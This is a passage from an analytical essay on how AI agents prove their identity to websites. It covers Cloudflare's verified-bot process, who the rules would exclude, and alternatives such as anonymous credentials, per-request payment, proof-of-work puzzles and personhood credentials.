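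The threshold of 5,000 messages a day protected most small email senders from the strictest rules. In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email delivery services, 36.9% of respondents were unfamiliar with the new requirements, but many of them may have sent too little email to be affected. Forbes' *Google's Gmail Upgrade* quotes a marketing website's claim that open and click rates had dropped considerably and that emails were reaching only people who already engaged with a brand. This hurts the marketers, though many of the people they were emailing may be pleased.

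A volume threshold would be harder to apply to agents than to email. An unauthenticated email still lists a sender domain, so Gmail can count the messages that use that domain. An unsigned agent that looks like Chrome has no identifier that a site could use to count its requests, and it may share its network address with many others. A hobbyist might therefore have to prove that they are a small operator before they could benefit from an exemption.

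### How far have agents come?

No company appears to have published the share of all agent requests that carry a valid signature. Cloudflare is well placed to measure it, but *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, calls verifiable identification "fundamental" without giving a figure. The closest available figure is Arkose's finding that 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions had a verified identity.

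| Proof | Available since | What made it compulsory | Latest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email authentication | 2007 for signatures | Gmail and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders, 2024 | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024 |
| Website encryption | Mid-1990s | Chrome's warnings, 2017–2018, though users can still continue | 95.1% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Signed phone calls | 2018 | US law, from 2021 | 54.8% of calls signed on arrival, August 2026 |
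| Signed agent requests | 2025 | Nothing yet | 2.3% of legitimate sessions with a verified identity, July to September 2026 |

The encryption figure comes from Cloudflare data in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

At a signing rate of 2.3%, a missing signature is very weak evidence of abuse. Arkose judged 77.4% of agent sessions legitimate. Even if the other 22.6% were all abusive and unsigned, the abusive share of unsigned sessions would be 23.0%, less than half a percentage point above the share for all sessions. That difference is too small to justify treating an agent differently.

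Large operators are still moving slowly. Google added instructions for checking its signatures to its documentation on May 4, 2026, but its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that some of its agents don't sign at all and the others don't sign every request. It advises sites to keep checking network addresses and browser names. A site that refused unsigned requests under Google's name would therefore turn away some genuine ones. A November copy of Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, which lists companies that sign requests or check signatures, describes signing as "still niche on the open web".

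Some sites reward agents that sign instead of punishing those that don't. Shopify announced in May that signed agents can qualify for higher request limits and certain actions, according to CHEQ, which sells protection against bots. Chowdhury proposes a similar approach, reasoning that a site can't force visitors to sign but can give more access to those who do. A site could let unsigned visitors read ordinary articles but require a signature for premium ones, and only signed requests could use a customer's subscription.

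A reward for signing can turn into a penalty for unsigned agents without any change in the rules. If sites allow signed agents 100 requests a minute and unsigned agents 10, the lower limit doesn't hurt unsigned agents as long as 10 is enough for what their users want. But once most agents can make 100, sites may design their shops for that rate, and an agent comparing forty fares at 10 requests a minute will seem broken.

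### What do the forecasts say?

Published forecasts mostly come from companies that sell related products, and they rarely cover when signatures will become compulsory. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, first expected bots to overtake people online at the end of 2027, then in early 2027. Bots overtook people in June 2026 by Cloudflare's count of requests for web pages, according to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). Prince attributed this to fast-growing agent traffic and said Cloudflare was working on the protocols that this volume would need.

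Prince's forecast was too cautious, which is some evidence that Cloudflare doesn't exaggerate to sell its products. But the forecast covered all bots, and crawlers probably account for much more of the crossover than agents do, since Packer found only one agent in 500 visitors as late as November. A rise in crawling gives sites a reason to want better identification, but it doesn't increase the number of honest agents that sign.

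More than a third of the crawler activity Cloudflare sees comes from bots that mix purposes such as search and AI training. Weiss and colleagues write that the company hopes to bring that share to zero by July 2027. This looks very ambitious because it depends heavily on Google, and Cloudflare has already dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training.

The most relevant forecast is in *What Web Bot Auth Means If You're Already Blocking AI Crawlers* (Kravcenko, 2026), which predicted in May that most traffic labeled as Google's would stay unsigned for at least another year. Kravcenko's company sells software for improving search rankings, so it has less to gain from fast adoption than Cloudflare does. The prediction is plausible because Google has been cautious about signing.

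Signing could spread faster among agents than among crawlers because a few products produce most agent traffic. Only about 2% of agents can prove who they are, and the railway in the example needs almost 80% of honest agents to sign before it benefits from refusing unsigned ones. But Muse alone made up 59% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security recorded in October. If Meta signed every request Muse makes, the signed share on the sites HUMAN measured could pass half within weeks, and every small developer's unsigned agent would look more suspicious.

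## Who would be excluded?

A small developer whose unsigned agent starts to look suspicious can sign its requests too, but a signature helps only on sites that recognise the signer. Some companies also expect developers to apply, wait for an invitation or pay. Suppose Jonas, who works alone, has written the agent that buys Maria's train ticket and wants it to work on as many sites as possible.

### Five applications for one developer

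Publishing a key is the easy part. Jonas needs a domain, which might cost 10 or 15 euros a year, and somewhere to host a small file. Nobody has to approve the key, so he can start signing the same day.

Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* describes the verification process that Cloudflare introduced for bots on August 28, 2026. To get his agent verified, Jonas fills in a form on the company's dashboard, stating what the agent does, how it uses the pages it reads and who runs it. Software then checks that the agent isn't already listed, that its name can't be confused with another bot's, and that its signature or other proof works. If it passes, Cloudflare can list it straight away. Otherwise a member of staff looks at it.

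According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the agent must also obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable request rate and not be found evading site owners' preferences. Laxman mentions no fee. PPC Land's *cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) notes that Cloudflare has published neither a target nor a current median for review times. Before August, an applicant could wait indefinitely and had to email support to find out whether anyone had looked at the form.

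Cloudflare gives conflicting accounts of what happens after it rejects an application. Laxman writes that the dashboard gives the reason and steps for fixing the problem, but according to Cloudflare's documentation, the dashboard doesn't show the reason and applicants should contact support. One account is presumably out of date. Jonas can correct his form and resubmit it, but neither source describes a formal appeal. Cloudflare can also remove an agent later, for example if its operator leaves a security flaw unpatched, and the documentation doesn't mention an appeal against that either.

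Jonas would find the card networks harder to plan for. Visa's introductory guide doesn't cover what approval costs, how long it takes or whether he could challenge a refusal, and he would probably have to apply to Mastercard separately.

Jonas can't simply apply for access at Walmart. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that the Agent Gateway is starting as a test for companies and developers, and that its web page describes access as limited and by invitation only. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as examples of assistants that can connect. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) also introduced new terms for AI agents, and the company may block an agent that breaks its rules. A customer whose agent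 misbehaves can revoke its access and return the goods, but neither news report mentions a way for a developer to contest a block.

Yelp wants agent operators to join its data licensing programme, but neither Owen nor Neely gives a price. A licence designed for companies that use reviews in bulk would probably not suit an agent that looks up one restaurant a week.

| What Jonas wants | Cost | Criteria | Waiting time | If refused |
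|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published key | A domain and his time | None | None | Nobody can refuse |
| Verified status at Cloudflare | No fee mentioned | Honest identification and good behaviour | Can be immediate, but no target | Correct and resubmit, no formal appeal described |
| Approval by Visa | Not in its introductory guide | Not in the guide | Not in the guide | Not in the guide |
| Access to Walmart's Gateway | None reported | Invitation, then Walmart's rules | None reported | No appeal reported |
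| Access to Yelp | A licence, price not reported | Payment | None reported | No appeal reported |

Jonas could probably manage any one of these applications, but each company decides separately, so he has to find time for all of them while also fixing bugs. Meta can assign staff to the job. Jonas seems able to meet Home Depot's condition that an agent identify itself and its customer, but Home Depot is working out the details with Meta, according to PYMNTS, and a method designed around Muse may not suit an agent with twelve users.

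### Does Cloudflare require a minimum amount of traffic?

Small developers have had a more specific complaint about Cloudflare. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, wrote that Cloudflare required applicants to have a minimum volume of traffic and dropped agents from its list when they had little or no traffic.

The first part of the complaint was true. Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, as it stood in November 2025, required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains. If an errand like Maria's takes forty pages, an agent would have needed to run more than 25 errands a day. Jonas and eleven friends, with one errand each a day, would make 480 requests, less than half of what they needed. The policy gives a technical reason for the rule, which is that Cloudflare looked for each bot in a sample of its traffic and might miss a smaller one. It doesn't mention removing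 quiet bots, so the only evidence for that part of the complaint is Nemethi's own account.

Cloudflare has probably dropped the rule. Its current criteria include no minimum, and neither do the automated checks that Laxman lists, though Cloudflare doesn't appear to have announced the change. The technical problem may remain, because Cloudflare still has to judge whether an agent behaves well, and fifty requests a day provide little evidence.

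### The same model on two computers

A signature identifies an agent's operator or the company whose machines send the requests, not the AI model. When Cloudflare introduced signed agents, it explained that an agent's infrastructure or remote browser signs the requests. The railway therefore can't tell from a signature which model chose the 8:12 train, and it doesn't need to know.

Suppose Jonas's agent uses an open-weight model. On Monday he runs it with a hosting company, and the agent uses one of the host's browsers. Its requests carry the host's signature, so a railway that trusts the host lets the agent use its site. On Tuesday he runs the same model, with the same instructions, on his computer at home. Its requests are unsigned unless he has set up his own key, and if he has, the signature comes from a domain the railway doesn't recognise. Either way, the railway may refuse the agent.

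Using a commercial model wouldn't solve this. If Jonas paid OpenAI for access to a model but ran the agent at home, OpenAI's servers would work out which button to press, but his own computer would send the request to the railway, so it wouldn't carry OpenAI's signature.

These rules don't exclude open-weight models themselves, but they remove part of the reason for using one. Many people download a model so they can run it themselves, without paying a host or letting the host see what they are doing. If sites admit only agents from known hosts, Jonas can still use the model he chose on those sites, but only by running it on a known host's computers.

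If all of his host's customers shared a key, Jonas's access would also depend on how the others behaved. A key of his own, like the ones Amazon planned to offer its customers, would fix that. But it might help him less, because sites that trust Amazon may not trust a customer they don't know.

Agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, fit the system particularly badly. The July 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* added signed agents to the verified class and labeled every entry "direct" or "intermediary". An entry is direct if a single operator sends all the requests, and intermediary if many people use the service but the operator runs the software. The OpenClaw project as a whole fits neither label, because its developers write the software but its users run it.

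Each OpenClaw user could apply separately as a direct operator. But Cloudflare checks that names don't overlap, so each would need a distinct name and a way to prove their agent's identity. A list of IP addresses would rarely work as proof, because home IP addresses change and Cloudflare treats it as a breach to list addresses that anyone else uses, including others in the household.

This is an inference from Cloudflare's rules, not a record of OpenClaw users being refused. Many of them may not need any status now, because an agent in a person's own browser can look like that person. Lacking status would become a problem for them if sites got better at recognising local agents, or if a bank started asking every visitor's software for proof.

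### Archives, researchers and new search engines

The best-known warning about researchers and archives concerns crawlers rather than agents. In *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Hogg and Hwang predicted that blocking AI crawlers by default would hurt academic research, web archives and new search engines. They cited Common Crawl, which maintains an open archive of the web and whose executive director had warned that efforts to remove content from such archives could "kill the open web". Most of this was a forecast, and the essay doesn't name a researcher or an archive that had lost access.

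Well-known institutions have since been able to get onto Cloudflare's list. Cloudflare has categories for academic research and for archives, and gives the Library of Congress, France's national library, the Internet Archive and Common Crawl as examples. But its rule against verifying bots that reproduce a site's content in full seems to conflict with including the Internet Archive, which exists to keep complete copies of pages. Either archives get an exception that the documentation leaves out, or Cloudflare doesn't count preservation as reproduction, and a new archive would want to know which before applying.

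Smaller projects have less secure access. A doctoral student who checks 500 pages a day would have fallen below the old traffic minimum, and may still find Cloudflare's form poorly suited to a three-month project. Some studies also lose their value if the researcher has to announce them. If a shop knows that a visitor is testing whether it charges some customers more, it can show that visitor the standard price. I expect compulsory identification to harm this kind of research more than it harms large archives, which have little reason to hide.

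Lee and Becker admit that the existing system already favours incumbent search engines over new ones. A small site that wants people to find it can't easily refuse a big search engine's crawler, even if the same crawler collects training data, but it loses almost nothing by refusing a newcomer's. They add that this gives newcomers a reason to be evasive as they try to catch up.

Cloudflare has responded by pressing companies to use separate crawlers for search and training. That could help a newcomer building only a search index, since very few sites that use Cloudflare block search crawlers. The newcomer would still need verified status to benefit, and would compete with companies that have closer ties to Cloudflare. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare began a pilot in July 2026 that shares signals from its network with OpenAI. If those signals help OpenAI decide which pages to fetch, a startup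 without them will be further behind.

### When the user can't take over

When a site refuses Maria's agent, she loses a few minutes and buys the ticket herself. Someone who can't see the page, control a mouse or follow a long form may not be able to do that.

Rules for agents don't affect screen readers. A screen reader reads a page aloud from the user's own browser, and the site receives the same requests as from any other visitor. But if a blind passenger asks an agent to compare trains and book one, the railway's rule for agents applies. Cloudflare's "Accessibility" category doesn't cover the passenger's agent, because it is for software that checks how accessible websites are. The agent belongs in the same category as Maria's, so a site that blocks that category blocks both.

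A site could make an exception for disabled users, but it would have to either ask them to disclose a disability or trust any agent that claimed to serve a disabled person. Some site operators may not think to make an exception. Neely describes the blocks at JPMorgan and Schwab but mentions no exception for customers who depend on an agent. The prediction that disabled people will lose access this way is not established, but it is plausible given how reCAPTCHA's limits on audio tests affected blind people.

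### Who can afford to be identifiable?

Maria is fairly anonymous when she uses Muse to read a public page. Even if Meta signed the request, the signature would be the same for millions of users, so the site would learn very little about her. But if Jonas is the only user of his agent, its signature identifies one person, and any two sites that compare their visitor records can tell that the same person visited both.

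People who run their own agents would lose the most privacy if signatures were compulsory, and many of them chose to run their own for privacy. They could switch to a hosted agent, but its operator would then know what they read. Someone looking for a shelter to escape a violent partner, or for a lawyer to sue an employer, may not want the site or a large AI company to know.

In a July 2026 Cloudflare post, Lee and Becker conceded that their proposed system for passing along operators' names might not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable". They acknowledged that small sources of traffic need privacy and suggested that companies explore private rate limiting, which would let a site limit a visitor's requests without learning who the visitor is. But the same post kept the default block on non-verified bots, so the identification rules are already in force, while private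 rate limiting is only a suggestion.

People could also be excluded because they can't pay. Cloudflare's November 2025 policy let companies apply to have a proxy listed (a service that passes on other people's traffic), but it excluded free virtual private networks, public proxies and proxies that use household connections. Abusers also use these services, so excluding them made sense as a security measure. But as a result, a company with a managed proxy could apply for recognition on behalf of its staff, while the provider of a free privacy service couldn't do so for its users.

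### The case against Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Cloudflare says it serves more than 20% of web domains. It sells bot management to site owners and rents browsers to developers, who can also run agents on its platform. Jonas might therefore need approval from a company that wants to sell him hosting.

This worried several people when Cloudflare introduced signed agents in August 2025. The most quoted objection came from an essay by Positive Blue, whom Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, identified as the programmer Jordi Montes. Montes agreed that agents need identities but objected to "an allowlist run by ONE company", and wanted portable proof of delegation that sites could check without asking Cloudflare. Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, raised a similar concern. Both stood to gain from an open web for agents. Montes had built a service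 that lets agents make and accept payments, and Tan's firm backs startups that would prefer not to need permission.

Hogg and Hwang worry that Cloudflare maintains its block list alone and could use it against a company that competes with one of its partners, but they give no example. They also overstate Cloudflare's reach. They first put its share of the market for bot protection and related software at over 82%, but later write that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots. The second claim can't be right if TechnologyChecker is even roughly correct that only about 19% of business domains have any bot-defence product.

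Cloudflare gives the browsers it rents out the lowest possible bot score, which is a little evidence against favouritism. But a company can have too much power without favouring itself. Ingram recalls that Cloudflare once stopped protecting KiwiFarms, a forum known for harassment, and that its chief executive called this a dangerous decision for an infrastructure company to make. So Cloudflare can withdraw protection from a site even when its management doubts that it should have that power.

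In Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many*, chief executive Or Lenchner argues that blanket blocks shut out small businesses because they make data collection more expensive without stopping it. He may be right that costs would rise, but Bright Data would receive some of that money, since it sells access to web data and the same post advertises its products to people whose agents get blocked.

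I find Nemethi's version the most convincing because it separates the standard from the list. Nemethi calls Web Bot Auth "the right primitive" but criticizes Cloudflare's position as the company that checks signatures, decides which ones deserve trust and sells the tools for acting on them. On this view, Jonas can use the same kind of signature, but more sites need a reason to trust it.

### Cloudflare's replies

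Cloudflare can fairly say that it doesn't own Web Bot Auth. The IETF controls the protocol, which is being developed as an open standard, and any site can use it without being a Cloudflare customer. But this doesn't help Jonas much at sites that leave the checking to Cloudflare.

The second reply is that anyone can run a registry. Cloudflare has published sample code for sites that want to use one, and predicts that sites will rely on third-party lists and keep their settings when they change content delivery networks. If a respected hobbyists' association ran a registry, Jonas might need only one application to reach all the sites that used it. But a registry has no effect until sites import it, and in October 2025 Cloudflare was still working on adding such lists to its own products.

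In the same post, Cloudflare describes a generous rule for signed agents, under which a site lets everyone in by default and acts only against an operator that sends too many requests. The default in Cloudflare's own basic product is closer to the opposite, since Jonas has to get approval before he starts.

Finally, site owners can decide whether to block agents, as Cloudflare says, but most keep the default setting. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) reported that the planned block on agents took effect in September. Cloudflare later reversed it. Jonas's agent could have lost access to pages with ads on new sites and regained it without any site owner changing their mind. This is the best evidence for the critics, although Cloudflare eventually used its power in the agents' favour.

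Site owners can also choose another supplier, such as Akamai. Amazon's cloud business, like Cloudflare, now sells a way to charge AI crawlers for access (Manic, 2026, *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You*). Competition should discourage these companies from blocking agents that their customers want. But unless they accept one another's lists, Jonas will have to apply to each new competitor separately.

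## Can agents be held to account without naming themselves to a gatekeeper?

Any list Jonas joined would help sites recognise his agent, but would also let them refuse it by name. EFF (2026), an American digital-rights group, objects that sites could use Web Bot Auth signatures to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid.

Sites may not always need an agent's name. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, reasons that bots do harm by working at a scale no person could match, so a site that could limit each visitor's requests wouldn't need to know who the visitor was. A limit of five would have prevented nearly all the damage from the agent that held 300 train seats without paying, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a bank, where a single fraudulent transfer can do serious harm.

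### From vetting to a ticket

Rescorla and Barnes designed Anonymous Bot Authentication to enforce limits like this without identifying anyone. An "anchor" vets agents, and a "moderator" enforces the limits for a site. The railway could be its own moderator or leave the job to another company. Suppose a hobbyists' association acts as the anchor for Jonas's agent:

1. Jonas shows the association that he meets its policy, for example by proving that he controls a domain.
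2. The association gives his agent an endorsement, which is a small signed file.
3. The agent visits the railway and sends its moderator a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the moderator that the agent has a valid endorsement, without revealing which one.
4. The moderator issues a credential with a usage limit, say 100 credits.
5. The agent presents the credential with each request. The moderator checks that enough credits remain, deducts the cost and returns a fresh credential. It never sees the balance, because it could otherwise recognise the agent as the visitor with 63 credits left.

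Without another safeguard, the agent could spend its credits, go back to step 3 and get 100 more. Each proof therefore includes a marker, which cryptographers call a nullifier. The agent computes it from the moderator's domain name, the current time window and a secret tied to its endorsement. The marker stays the same all day at the railway, so the moderator can refuse an endorsement it has already accepted that day. The marker is different at a hotel with a different moderator, so the two businesses can't match their markers.

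The drafts behind this design don't yet agree on the marker. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) derives it from the secret and the time window but not the moderator's name. Rescorla and Barnes have flagged this omission because it could stop an agent from reusing its endorsement elsewhere. It could also let sites track an agent by comparing markers.

### Two agents with one anchor

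Suppose the association also endorses Lena's agent. The railway charges one credit for a page and 20 for an unpaid hold on a seat, and its time window is one day. Jonas's agent opens forty fare pages for Maria and has 60 credits left. Lena's agent malfunctions and tries to hold 300 seats, but its credits run out after five. It can't redeem its endorsement again because the moderator has already seen its marker. The holds tie up 270 euros' worth of tickets instead of 16,200, and Jonas's agent can carry on.

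The railway knows that one of the association's agents held the five seats, but not whose agent it was. On Saturday Lena's agent can redeem its endorsement again and hold five more. A longer window would keep her agent out for longer, but it would also make an honest agent that ran out of credits wait longer.

Rescorla and Barnes accept this trade-off deliberately. A site can still limit each agent's requests, or require that agents meet a condition such as certification, but it can't keep a list of individual agents to block or admit, and it can't audit what one agent did. The railway can't ask Lena to search her logs, nor can it warn the hotel about her. The system therefore limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't hold anyone to account for that damage.

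The limit is only as strong as the anchor's vetting. Schlesinger and colleagues point out in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026) that an abuser who has E endorsements and can take X actions with each can take X × E actions in total. At five seats per endorsement, holding 300 seats takes 60 endorsements. If each requires only a 10-euro domain, a reseller who makes 20 euros a seat would spend 600 euros to make 6,000. A fee of $100 per endorsement, one of the policies Rescorla and Barnes mention, would take most of the first day's profit, but Jonas would have to pay it too.

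Anonymity also depends on how many members' agents use the same service. If Jonas is the only member of the association whose agent uses the railway, the railway can guess that the agent is his. His home network address may also reveal who he is, since the credential doesn't hide it.

### Does any of this exist yet?

The amount of computation looks manageable. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) reports that a server took about 1.8 milliseconds to check and renew a credential with Anonymous Credit Tokens, the scheme behind the credits in this example. Maria's forty fare pages would need roughly 70 milliseconds of server time and 80 kilobytes of extra traffic. One kind of single-use token took less than a tenth as long to issue and check, but a site can't adjust the limit after issuing them. The zero-knowledge proof in step 3 takes much more computation, so the agent makes it only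 when it needs a new credential.

An agent also has to receive its renewed credential before it can make another request, so it can't open forty pages at once. Cloudflare describes another scheme that allows simultaneous requests, but a site can't revoke those credentials after issuing them.

Simpler anonymous tokens are already in wide use. Cloudflare has used a protocol called Privacy Pass since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). Apple uses it for its Private Relay service, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. Mozilla notes that these systems work partly because a few companies agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them.

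Anonymous Bot Authentication has no such agreement behind it and no known deployment. Rescorla and Barnes warn that it hasn't had significant security analysis, and they rebuilt it on different drafts between April and July 2026. In May the IETF set up a mailing list for those drafts, but not a working group. A finished standard looks unlikely before 2028.

### Who would be the anchors?

Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the companies that issue certificates to websites. A fairly small number of independent anchors would publish their policies, and each site would choose which to accept. A large content delivery network could run its own anchor, but a small site couldn't, because few agents would register with it.

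If Cloudflare were the anchor, Jonas would still need its approval, and it could reject him. Once he was approved, the credential wouldn't show Cloudflare which sites his agent visited, and no site could use it to single him out.

The browser makers want a much wider choice of anchors. On June 22, 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. Mozilla suggests that almost any site that knows its users could be an anchor. Such a site might endorse someone who pays for a virtual private network, has a verified phone number or keeps an account in good standing.

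PACT could help Jonas more than any approval process. Each of his twelve users could bring an endorsement from a company that already knows them, and he wouldn't need one. Schlesinger and colleagues describe an agent that presents its user's credential, so the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. The site can't tell from the credential whether the user or the agent is clicking. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at the London workshop where the design began regarded browser agents as part of the user's own software.

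An operator could also endorse its own agents. That would suit Meta, which has millions of users, so an endorsement would reveal little about which of them an agent acts for. Jonas has only twelve users, so each would be easier to identify, and few sites would trust him to vouch for his own agents.

The blog rud.is (2026) warns that PACT would create an oligopoly of trusted issuers and break archive crawlers, security research, Tor, small browsers and anything else that has no relationship with an issuer. It also expects people to farm tokens, which would push sites back towards the hardware checks that sank Google's Web Environment Integrity. Mozilla's design addresses part of this worry by giving visitors with no endorsement a CAPTCHA or a login page, as happens now. But a site could drop that alternative once most of its customers had tokens.

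PACT hides which anchor endorsed a visitor, because an endorsement from a dating site, for example, would reveal something private. The railway must therefore give every newcomer the same starting allowance, even if it trusts some anchors much more than others. It also can't tell which anchor is letting abusers in.

Mozilla fears that sites would respond by accepting only a few safe anchors, which would become the new gatekeepers. It proposes an encrypted scoring system that would show how much abuse came through each anchor without exposing any user. But the section on this system in the July architecture draft is still a one-line placeholder, so I don't think the designers have answered the objection about oligopoly yet.

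Anchors therefore replace the lists as gatekeepers, but with less power. Jonas needs one accepted anchor instead of approval from every list, and he can look for another if the first refuses him. But if the railway leaves moderation to Cloudflare, it probably also lets Cloudflare decide which anchors to accept. Anonymity doesn't fully answer EFF's objection either, because a site could accept only an anchor that endorses operators who pay.

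### Paying for each request

An agent could also pay for access. Under x402, an open payment protocol, a site answers a request with "402 Payment Required" and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. This proves that somebody paid but needn't reveal who.

If sites charged per request, Jonas wouldn't have to apply to anyone. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per request, forty fare pages would cost Maria four cents. But 300 seat holds would cost a reseller only 30 cents, so a price that honest users accept won't stop abuse that pays well. A refundable deposit of five euros per hold would probably work better, because it would tie up 1,500 euros of the reseller's money.

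Payment isn't fully private. Public blockchains keep a permanent record of transfers, so anyone who links a wallet to Maria can look up what it has paid for.

Companies have begun to offer sites a way to collect these payments. Amazon's cloud business and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase added x402 to Amazon's content delivery network in June 2026, according to The Defiant. Cloudflare has a similar service in closed beta for American sellers and names the investor network Stocktwits among its first users. Cloudflare sends crawlers a billion "402" responses a day requesting payment, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the requests are paid.

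On August 4, Cloudflare announced wallets for agents. The Block's *Cloudflare kicks off stablecoin wallet rollout for AI agents* (2026) reports that users could only reserve a name at first, and that funding and payments would come later. Owners will be able to limit an agent's spending by merchant and by transaction.

The wallets come with an identity tool, cloudflare.pay, which will let shops confirm that an agent acts for its user, according to Roberts (2026). *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) notes that the identity is optional. But if shops came to expect it, paying would again depend on Cloudflare's approval.

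### Making the visitor's computer work

Anubis, free software that the programmer Xe Iaso released in 2025, requires visitors to use computing time. The visitor's browser has to find a number that, combined with the site's challenge, produces a code starting with several zeros. Each digit of the code has 16 possible values, so four zeros take 65,536 tries on average (16 to the power of 4). At a million tries a second, that takes less than a tenth of a second.

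Jonas needs no name, money or approval to pass a proof-of-work challenge, only an agent that can run the script. Several open-source projects use one called Anubis to protect small servers from crawlers. But a solution proves only that a computer did some work. If a rented processor makes a million tries a second and costs five cents an hour, a dollar buys about 1.1 million solutions. CAPTCHA farms used to sell a thousand solved CAPTCHAs for a dollar.

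Harder puzzles would require more computation from abusers, but a rented server will always solve them faster than an old phone. In August 2025 Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts software projects, reported that AI crawlers had started solving Anubis's puzzles. The puzzles may still slow down crude crawlers. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest using a puzzle more narrowly, to stop attackers from flooding a moderator with false proofs.

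### Proving that a person is behind the agent

In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it. The person can then prove this to a site without giving a name. They have a different pseudonym at each site and keep it when they return.

Because Lena's pseudonym lasts, the railway could ban it for a year, which it couldn't do with Anonymous Bot Authentication. She couldn't return under another pseudonym unless she had a credential from a second issuer. Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use the credentials to vouch for agents acting on their behalf. Jonas then wouldn't need approval, but each of his users would need a credential.

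To rule out duplicates, an issuer has to know a lot about people. It might check government documents or, like the company World, scan their irises. People who lack documents or don't trust the issuer would be left out. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and proof that a person exists doesn't show that their agent will behave well.

Cloudflare describes PACT in similar language, as a way for sites that know about "personhood" to show that a human is involved. But in Mozilla's explanation, an endorsement only needs to be hard to collect in bulk, and one person may hold several. That makes PACT easier to join and to abuse than a true personhood system.

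### Letting several curators decide

Open registries would spread out the power to approve operators but keep their names visible. Cloudflare suggests that a curator could take requests for entries on a public page.

A listing proves that a curator has accepted whoever holds the agent's key. To get one, Jonas needs a domain and has to apply. Sites can still block him individually, and the railway could contact him about a fault, which it can't do with an anonymous visitor. But a curator with standards high enough to keep abusers out might also reject Jonas, just as Cloudflare could.

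### Who would get back in?

Assuming that sites accept each method, the people and projects at risk of exclusion would fare roughly as follows:

| Who | Anonymous credentials | Payment | Puzzles | Personhood credentials | Several registries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | With one accepted anchor, or through their users | Yes | Yes | Through their users | With one curator's approval |
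| People who run open-weight models at home | With an endorsement | Yes | Yes | With a credential | Only with their own key and listing |
| People who need privacy | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Researchers who can't announce themselves | Within the limits | If they can pay | Yes | Within the limits | No |
| Archives and new search engines | With a high enough limit | At high cost | At some cost | Poor fit | Yes |
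| People who can't pay | If endorsement is free | No | Yes | If the credential is free | Yes, if listing is free |

Jonas and an archive differ mostly in scale. At a tenth of a cent per page, an archive that copied a billion pages would owe a million dollars. A limit meant to stop one person from holding too many seats would also stop a crawler after a few dozen pages. Archives have little to hide, so a registry suits them better than anonymity.

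Disabled people who depend on agents would gain most from the version of PACT in which an agent carries its user's credential. The railway wouldn't have to make an exception for them or ask about a disability, because the credential would look the same whether they or their agent made the booking. The railway's site could still recognise the agent by its behaviour and refuse it.

None of these methods would make Amazon want Muse in its shop, but Yelp already admits agents whose operators pay. If Yelp sold single pages over x402, an agent that looked up one restaurant a week could pay for just that page instead of a data licence.
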